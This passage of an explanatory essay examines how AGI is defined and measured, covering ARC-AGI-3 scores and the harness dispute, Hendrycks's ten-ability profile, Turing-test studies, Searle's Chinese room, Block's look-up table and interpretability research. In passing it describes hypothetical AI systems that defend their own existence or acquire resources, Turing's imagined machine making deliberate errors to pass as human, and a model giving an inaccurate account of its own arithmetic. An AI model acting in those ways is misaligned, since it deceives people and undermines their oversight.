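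The foundation suspects that some of this skill came from training on similar puzzles after all, perhaps without developers intending it. Developers can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on puzzles presented as grids of numbers, it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are ARC's colours, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or included its colour key. The model had evidently seen ARC material, though this does not show how much that exposure contributed to its score.

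ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Each game gets harder over several levels.

For each level an AI completes, the scoring divides the number of actions a fairly efficient human first-time player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. If the human took 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 earns 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human.

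ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions, so an AI can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. The scoring also leaves out the enormous amount of text used to train the model. The test therefore measures how much experience of a new game a system needs, and it relies on the games being unfamiliar to keep prior knowledge from deciding the result.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

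### One model, two scores

The table gives the leading results that ARC Prize verified on the games it uses to test commercial models. The March figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper.

| Date (2026) | Model | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
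| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March score is not strictly comparable with the later ones. According to a repost of ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation later changed the standard prompt to invite models to carry information forward from one move to the next and, because of the cost, did not retest the six earlier models. A better prompt might have helped Opus 4.6 somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

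The two September scores belong to the same OpenAI model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra has to decide what to write in its notes, and it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations, which preserve that reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long.

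OpenAI had objected to the official harness five weeks before the Astra launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked out each game afresh at every move because the harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also suggest that the harness held scores down. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

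People playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems odd to compare them with a model whose harness makes it forget. But the Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to win with it. The foundation also had good reason to distrust specially built harnesses. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter is different because OpenAI designed its features for long conversations in general.

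The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, but 99.9% is more informative about what people can do with Astra, since anyone who wants a capable system will use the software that makes it capable.

Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting on the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

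ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, but much of what people learn, such as how to run a school or calm an angry customer, has neither. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argued that the games make the same demands as real tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Both statements can be true, because failing the games was good evidence that a system lacked something general, while passing them shows these abilities in one kind of setting.

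The foundation plans to build a harder test, as it did after the earlier sets. It announced in advance that it would keep measuring whatever gap remained between people and machines, though doing so may seem to change the standard once machines meet it. The drawback is that no score on an existing test can establish that AGI has arrived.

### Ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead set a fixed standard, defining AGI as an AI with at least the range of mental abilities, and the skill in each, of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on test scores. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each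 a maximum of 10 points, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
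| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. The tests for that ability are tasks most adults find easy, such as recalling an address they heard earlier in the day or the plot of a film they saw last weekend. The numbers that make up a language model normally stay fixed after training, so the model starts each conversation with no trace of the previous one unless other software saved something from it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

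Developers work around the problem by giving the model long records of what has happened so far, or by letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" and think they make models look more general than they are. The Provider Adapter seems to be an example. It helped Astra remember its reasoning during a game, but a condensed record of one game is not a lasting improvement in skill. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. People with poor memories manage surprisingly well with notebooks, though Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long records take a lot of computation and will fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

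The website by Hendrycks and colleagues gives profiles for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but OpenAI has since released stronger models. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that on-the-spot reasoning has improved, but one benchmark is not enough to infer the rest of a 2026 profile.

### How to average

The total treats the ten abilities as interchangeable. An AI that scores 100% on nine of them and zero on the tenth has an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero. If the other abilities depend on the missing one, the 90% figure is very misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn against relying on the total, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores beside it.

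Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes the objection further. He argues that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every area, because human abilities depend on one another and a complex system can do only as much as its weakest part allows. His measure therefore averages the results from a continuous range of means, running from the arithmetic through the geometric to the harmonic, which low scores pull down even further. On this measure, GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%.

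One of his examples shows how much the choice matters. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise by only three percentage points, but its geometric mean would more than triple, from 16% to over 50%.

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than zero because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from collapsing. He describes this floor as too small to affect the scores, but it does affect the averages. If the floor were 1%, which nobody could distinguish from zero in a test of this kind, GPT-5's 24% would become about 36%. So 24% is not a precise measurement of how far GPT-5 was from AGI.

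Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24% than to its ordinary average. This is weak support, since the percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance.

A more basic difficulty is that some abilities are less necessary to the rest. A person born deaf would score close to zero on auditory processing, and a strict geometric mean would then put her general intelligence near zero, which is absurd. Memory storage is a better candidate for an essential ability, because without it a system cannot build on what it learned yesterday. The right way to combine the scores depends on which weaknesses disable a system, and a formula that treats all ten abilities alike cannot identify them.

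### The dispute over the "AGI era"

OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026 and, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. Knoop replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The comparison that spread fastest, which TNW admits it also published, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. On that same harness Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. OpenAI's launch post also quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling Astra a "meaningful step change", which he could say without calling it AGI.

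Results from other tests at the launch were more mixed. TNW reports that Astra matched its predecessor on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and did worse on tasks such as banking support and scientific programming.

Astra's result is serious evidence of intelligence under Chollet's definition, since learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need is close to what he means by the term. But the definition also requires efficient learning of any skill a human can acquire, and 55 games of one type are a small sample of those skills.

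The 99.9% score is much weaker evidence of AGI under the ten-ability definition. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points. Even a perfect reasoning score for Astra would add only three points to GPT-5's 57%. Someone claiming AGI by this definition would have to show that Astra can see, hear, remember and avoid making things up as well as an educated adult.

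In 2023, Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that makes the argument less all-or-nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as setting levels by percentiles of performance. On such a scale, a system that outperformed half of a comparison group would rank below one that outperformed 99% of it. OpenAI and its critics would then have to say which people they were comparing Astra with, and on which tasks. They couldn't answer that with a single benchmark score, but they would at least be disagreeing about something measurable.

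None of these definitions supports announcing AGI on the basis of ARC-AGI-3 alone. The label can matter commercially because companies have used the term in contracts, but withholding it does not make Astra less capable.

### When to worry

If Chollet is right about intelligence, people should pay attention when systems start coping quickly with situations nobody prepared them for. People can list what a system has practised and guard against those things, but that works badly against a fast learner, which may get around a new security measure after a few attempts. By this standard, Astra's efficiency on unfamiliar games is more worrying than another high score in mathematics would be.

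But as with Legg and Hutter's measure, a low score doesn't prove that a machine is safe. A machine with built-in skill at breaking into computers could score low because it had almost nothing to learn. The foundation's own paper says that current models can automate work wherever they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers. Computer intrusion often provides such a check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Developers, or criminals with enough money, could buy dangerous skill as others bought skill at chess.

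The ten-ability score isn't a reliable warning of danger either. A system that scores zero for memory storage may find it harder to carry out a plan over several months, though a file of notes could partly make up for that. A zero for hearing would hardly hinder an attack on a power grid. Percentile levels would at least show ability rising by stages, but a high rank across many ordinary tasks could hide a much higher rank at a dangerous one.

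Hendrycks and colleagues make this separation themselves by listing systems that could arrive before or after AGI. One could design and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Another could run sophisticated cyberattacks on energy grids or financial systems. Others could acquire resources and defend their own existence, or do all the research needed to build more advanced AI without human help. A government that waited for an AGI score of 100% before taking precautions might face any of these systems before then.

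## Intelligence as understanding, which a program only imitates

Definitions of intelligence based on success, learning or range of abilities don't require a system to understand what its own words mean. Many philosophers think this understanding separates intelligence from a good imitation of it, and that a machine could therefore meet all three definitions without being intelligent. Their opponents reply that we judge whether other people understand only by watching what they say and do. Turing gave this reply in 1950, and philosophers still argue about it.

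### The imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a person from a machine.

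Typing hides the machine's looks and voice, which have nothing to do with thinking. Turing knew that the game still put machines at a disadvantage, because a machine might think so differently from a person that it would give itself away. Losing would therefore be weak evidence that a machine can't think, but he thought winning should be enough to show that it can.

In Turing's sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the respondent answers 105,621, which is too low by 100. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

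Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it actually felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person. In practice people follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet had "a summer's day" rather than "a spring day", and the machine replying that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. If it could keep this up, he doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss it as a simple contrivance. (The same paper answers Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people order it to do, which bears on whether people stay in control of programs.)

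### Machines that pass

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling machine from human after five minutes of questioning. Machines met this prediction roughly two decades late. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online version in which each judge talked to a single partner. The best set-up of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. In a controlled repeat, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), GPT-4 was judged human 54% of the time and people 67%.

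In 2025 the same two researchers ran a version closer to Turing's own, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the peer-reviewed account. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at once, knowing one was a machine, and had to pick the human after five minutes. The judges were undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and paid volunteers from the internet. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part across all the experiments, including a repeat with 15-minute conversations.

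The researchers gave some of the models a persona prompt, written instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| System | Persona prompt | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA (hand-written program, 1960s) | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

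Judges would pick a flawless imitation as the human 50% of the time, because they would be guessing. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they could tell it apart from people better than chance, but they mistook the machine's manner for the human one. Even without the persona, judges correctly identified GPT-4.5 only 64% of the time, which meets Turing's forecast.

Ben Bergen, one of the two researchers, told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He doesn't conclude that GPT-4.5 has human intelligence, because the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and he thinks this is not the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. The deliberate error in Turing's sum suggests that Turing expected some of this. But Bergen is right about what judges attend to. In the 2023 experiment, they based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and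 emotional traits (27%). The persona more than doubled GPT-4.5's score, and it can't have made the model better at reasoning. ELIZA also fooled some judges for five minutes, though it mostly turns the user's statements back into questions.

Imitation can be tested on more than conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including captioning pictures, associating words and estimating colours, and had 1,916 human judges try to tell the results apart. They found that the gap between the systems and people is narrowing. Better imitation on more tasks would still not persuade anyone who thinks that imitation is the wrong thing to measure.

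### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that programs only imitate understanding comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which discusses programs that answered questions about short stories. For example, given a story in which a man received a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never mentioned this. Some researchers claimed that the program understood the story.

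Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. Someone passes in three batches of Chinese writing. The rules tell him how to match symbols across the batches by shape alone, and which symbols to pass back out. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he returns are answers. The rules are so good that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also pass in stories and questions in English, and he answers those well too.

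From outside, Searle's answers in Chinese are as good as his answers in English. But he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese, even though he does everything a computer running the program would do. He argued that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either.

He later put the argument in four steps:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form (their syntax).
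2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things (their semantics).
3. Handling symbols by form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is there to support step 3. Searle did not say that machines can't think. He thought the brain is a machine that does, because of causal powers that its biology gives it, and that another machine with the same powers could think as well. What he denied was that a machine could get them just by running the right program. A computer simulation of a rainstorm, he said, leaves nobody drenched. (He also came to think that such machines pose no threat of their own, but that takes a further argument.)

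The rainstorm comparison is weaker than it looks, because some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculation is a calculation, and a computer that simulates a chess player plays chess. People disagree about whether understanding is more like the storm or the calculation.

### Three replies to Searle

According to the **systems reply**, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

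Defenders of the reply say that Searle would then contain two minds, one that speaks English and another that speaks Chinese, and that the English speaker would have no access to the other. Searle found this absurd. He said that the English-speaking part of him knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese-speaking part knows only that one squiggle follows another.

It does sound absurd, but perhaps partly because the story hides how much work the man has to do. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each fragment of text. A man doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years per fragment. Intuitions about somebody shuffling cards in a room are a poor guide to a process like that. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, so the whole may understand something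 that a part doesn't, though this doesn't show that it does.

According to the **robot reply**, a computer shut in a box could not know what "hamburger" means, but one in a robot with a camera, arms and legs could, because its symbols would connect to things in the world. Searle noticed that this already makes understanding depend on more than the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know that, and they are all squiggles to him. The robot reply has become more relevant as developers train language models on pictures and sound as well as text, though if Searle is right, the extra senses add only more symbols.

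The **brain simulator reply** supposes that the program imitates, neuron by neuron, the brain of a Chinese speaker who hears a story and answers questions about it. If we deny that this machine understands, we seem to have to deny that the speaker does too. Searle responded by imagining that the man in his Chinese room operates a set of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open, the water flows, and the right answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything, because the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity without its causal powers.

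Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who commented on the paper when it appeared, objected with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the old cells did. She would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view her words would at some point stop meaning anything, and neither she nor anyone else could report the change. Searle never said which causal powers produce understanding or how to test for them. Step 3 is plausible, but it rests on an intuition about the room, and critics who don't share that intuition have no other reason to accept the step.

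### A machine with all the answers

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that only looks up its replies, whereas Searle's room at least carries out some process between question and answer. The machine's programmers write down every sensible conversation of, say, an hour's length. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with everything said so far and types out the next line. It would pass the test every time, but the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in lecture slides by Grant, 2022).

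Nobody could build it, because it would have to store too many messages. If messages are 100 characters long and use 30 symbols (the letters, a space and a few punctuation marks), there are 30^100, or about 10^148, possibilities for the judge's first message alone. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^68 messages.

Most of those messages are gibberish, but Block's table would be too large to build even without them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit per letter, which makes each new letter about as hard to predict as a coin toss. On that estimate, there are about 2^100, or 10^30, plausible messages of 100 characters. Three of them in a row can occur in about 10^90 ways, so by the judge's third message the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the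 observable universe.

Block's example refutes the claim that intelligence is simply the ability to give sensible replies, because the machine has that ability and nearly everyone agrees it isn't intelligent. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* reports that philosophers mostly agree that behaviour alone doesn't settle whether something is intelligent, and lists Block's paper among the reasons.

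The example does not refute the weaker claim that sensible replies are good evidence of intelligence. A look-up table of this kind could not fit inside the universe, so any machine that passes a long and searching test must be working out its replies. For this reason, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber has suggested adding a size limit to Turing's test.

The same arithmetic rules out a common description of language models, that they just retrieve things from a massive look-up table. *Against LLM reductionism* disputes this description, along with several other ways of explaining the models away. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up a few hundred gigabytes, or around 10^12 bits. It memorizes some passages, but it can't store replies to more than a tiny fraction of the 10^30 plausible short messages. It must compute its replies to the rest in some way. That computation might be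 shallow, so showing that a model is not Block's machine doesn't show that it understands.

### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article published in *Nature* in February 2026, four researchers from philosophy, computer science and linguistics claimed that the question had been answered (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, with both breadth and depth. They don't require a machine to do all of them because no individual human can.

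Their argument descends from Turing's polite convention. They say that people credit one another with intelligence because of what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside anyone's head, and that it would be biased to ask more of a machine. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, describes three levels of evidence. A system reaches the lowest by holding an adequate conversation, and the next by winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues say that the best language models have reached the lower two levels, and that general intelligence is the best explanation of this.

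They also argue against requirements that they think people apply only to machines. They say a machine doesn't need to be perfect, since people misremember things too. Nor does it need a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Daniel Story, commenting under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, pointed out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body, and then call it human-centred bias to ask for that.

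Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised a more fundamental objection in the same discussion. He accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but says a good inference has to use everything known about the case, including how the behaviour came about. He compares it to judging whether something is fruit. A quick look is enough in a grocer's shop, but not if you know that many people have been making things that look like fruit.

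An example with invented numbers shows why this is sound reasoning rather than prejudice. Suppose a wax apple looks real at a glance nine times out of ten, and a real apple always does. If one apple in a thousand is wax, an apple that looks real has less than a 0.1% chance of being wax. If half the apples are wax, the chance is 47%, though the apple looks the same. Engineers have built language models to produce what people would write, so fluent writing is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

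It is still evidence, and how much weaker it is depends on facts about models that the comparison doesn't supply. Maudlin goes further, telling another commenter that no output, however good, could persuade him by itself, because the look-up table shows that an unintelligent system can produce it. He considers the table's size irrelevant, and adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. That last claim assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he set out to show.

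The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to the definition. Anyone who defines gold as a yellow metal can "prove" that pyrite is gold. Similarly, he argues, a definition that lists tasks can't distinguish intelligence from mimicry, because a good mimic could also do the tasks. For him, intelligence is essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another. Skill at mathematics or language normally follows from these capacities but isn't the same thing, as an infant or someone with brain damage may show.

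Feser is right that the definition can't settle the argument with people who think machines only mimic intelligence. He argues that we already know from how computers work that they only mimic it. Stage magicians use sleight of hand, so a better trick is more convincing but still isn't magic. Similarly, he says, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meanings.

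But brain cells seem to be in the same position. A neuron fires because of voltages and chemicals, not because of what a sentence means. If that rules out understanding in a computer, it should also rule it out in a brain, unless people have something more. Feser thinks they do, because he holds that the human intellect is not wholly material. Readers who don't share that view have much less reason to accept the comparison with stage magic.

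In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies *Nature* published, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs, although only people are black boxes. Nobody fully knows how minds produce behaviour, but engineers designed language models, and Vannacci argues that their known mechanism, adjusting numbers to predict the next fragment of text, is enough to explain what they do without bringing in intelligence. Vannacci says that establishing artificial general intelligence would require evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

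No machine could meet that condition, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. The same may be true of brains, and a complete neuroscience would hardly prove that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci also makes the mechanism sound better understood than it is. Engineers know how they adjusted the numbers, but they mostly don't know what the adjusted numbers do. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Saying only that "it predicts text" is like saying only that a chess champion wants to win, which is true but leaves out how she finds her moves.

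### Looking inside

If Maudlin is right that the way a system produces its answers is relevant, then evidence from inside the system could count for intelligence as well as against it. Sceptics often say that language models have only statistics about words and no model of the world that the words describe, and researchers have begun to test this claim.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The model learned to predict the next move, and fewer than one in a thousand of its predictions were illegal. The error rate was almost as low when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not simply memorized games. They then trained a second, much smaller program, called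 a probe, to use the numbers computed inside the model to identify which squares held which pieces, and it was nearly always right.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's internal numbers to represent the same board with one disc flipped to the other colour. The model's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board. It evidently kept a record of the board and used it to choose moves. This is good evidence against the view that predicting the next item can yield only surface statistics, though the model handled only one small, orderly domain.

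Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found something similar in full-sized language models. Simple probes could read off the approximate latitude and longitude of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical figures and events. Anthropic (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, looked at how its model Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model had already activated the idea of "rabbit" as a possible ending, and it then wrote the line to lead up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead.

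The same Anthropic research also contains evidence for the sceptics' view. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach, carrying the one. That explanation came from what people write about addition, not from the process the model had used. People are often wrong about how they do things too, but this is a reason to distrust a model's account of its own understanding.

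Other internal models are badly flawed. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models gave valid routes nearly every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the routes implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over others at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

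This result is awkward for Chen and colleagues, who answer the objection about world models by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. The taxi model looked excellent until a street was closed, which is a change of exactly that kind. They could fairly reply that it was a small model trained only on routes. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers and researchers, a commenter pointed to evidence on both sides and concluded that models have mastered some real parts of human intelligence and have barely started on others. That conclusion fits these experiments better than a simple yes or no.

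This evidence doesn't affect Searle's argument. He would say that an internal map made of numbers is more syntax, and that the man in the room could work through it without learning what an Othello board was. The evidence does count against the claim that models merely look things up or repeat likely phrases, an empirical claim that many critics of AI rely on.

### Right answers, wrong grounds

A model's errors can also help show whether it understands. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) point out that an exam tests only a few cases, and the examiner assumes that anyone who passes could handle the rest. This works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme, for example, can nearly always recognize one. If a model's errors follow different patterns, it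 could pass the exam without the understanding the exam is meant to test. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed when asked to use the concepts they had just defined. On a scale where 1 means doing no better than guessing, their average failure rate was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of the concept, and 0.40 for both producing examples and editing them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

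These results support Maudlin's view, because they show that the same exam score can mean different things in a person and in a machine. They weaken Chen and colleagues' claim that fairness demands the same standard for both. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so we can't infer much about current systems from the exact rates. And failures can be evidence against understanding only if success would have been evidence for it. Searle and Feser therefore can't use a botched rhyme as evidence, because they think a model that never botched one would understand just as little.

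Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied to the *Nature* article, and their expanded version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, compares the grounds on which people and models reach correct answers. In one experiment, people and models rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to give a confident verdict anyway. A test that recorded only the verdicts would have missed this difference. Such overconfidence is a practical defect however "intelligence" is defined, because someone who relies on a model needs to know when it is guessing. It makes the model's answers in hard cases less trustworthy than its record in easy ones suggests, but it doesn't show that a system is unintelligent because it reaches its answers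 in a different way.

The philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, says that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes rule partly for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions doesn't learn those reasons. One commenter objected that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, since a clever student with the same reading would make the same mistake. Another thought that developers could train a model to take unwritten reasons into account. Leiter replied that the models are still less intelligent than people who know what courts are really doing, and are in any case only very good mimics. If a model does learn to rule as judges do, Leiter will have to give up this example, but he could still hold that the model is a mimic.

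## Arguments that machines will never match human performance

A language model that learned to decide cases exactly as judges do would give litigants the same rulings, even if Leiter still called it a mimic. Searle's Chinese room also answers as well as a native speaker. Someone can therefore deny that machines think and still expect them to outperform humans at science, fraud or war.

Other sceptics argue that people can do things that no machine will ever do. If they are right, and a machine would need those abilities to overpower people, the danger from superhuman machines disappears. Their arguments are easier to test than Searle's, because each implies that machines will fail at something.

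### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions and rules for deriving statements from them, exact enough for a machine to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains. He constructed one that in effect reads "This statement cannot be proved in the system." A consistent system can't prove this statement, because a proof would make it false, so the statement is true.

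The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so someone with enough paper could write out its workings as proofs in a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
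3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the machine can't do everything that a mind can do.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

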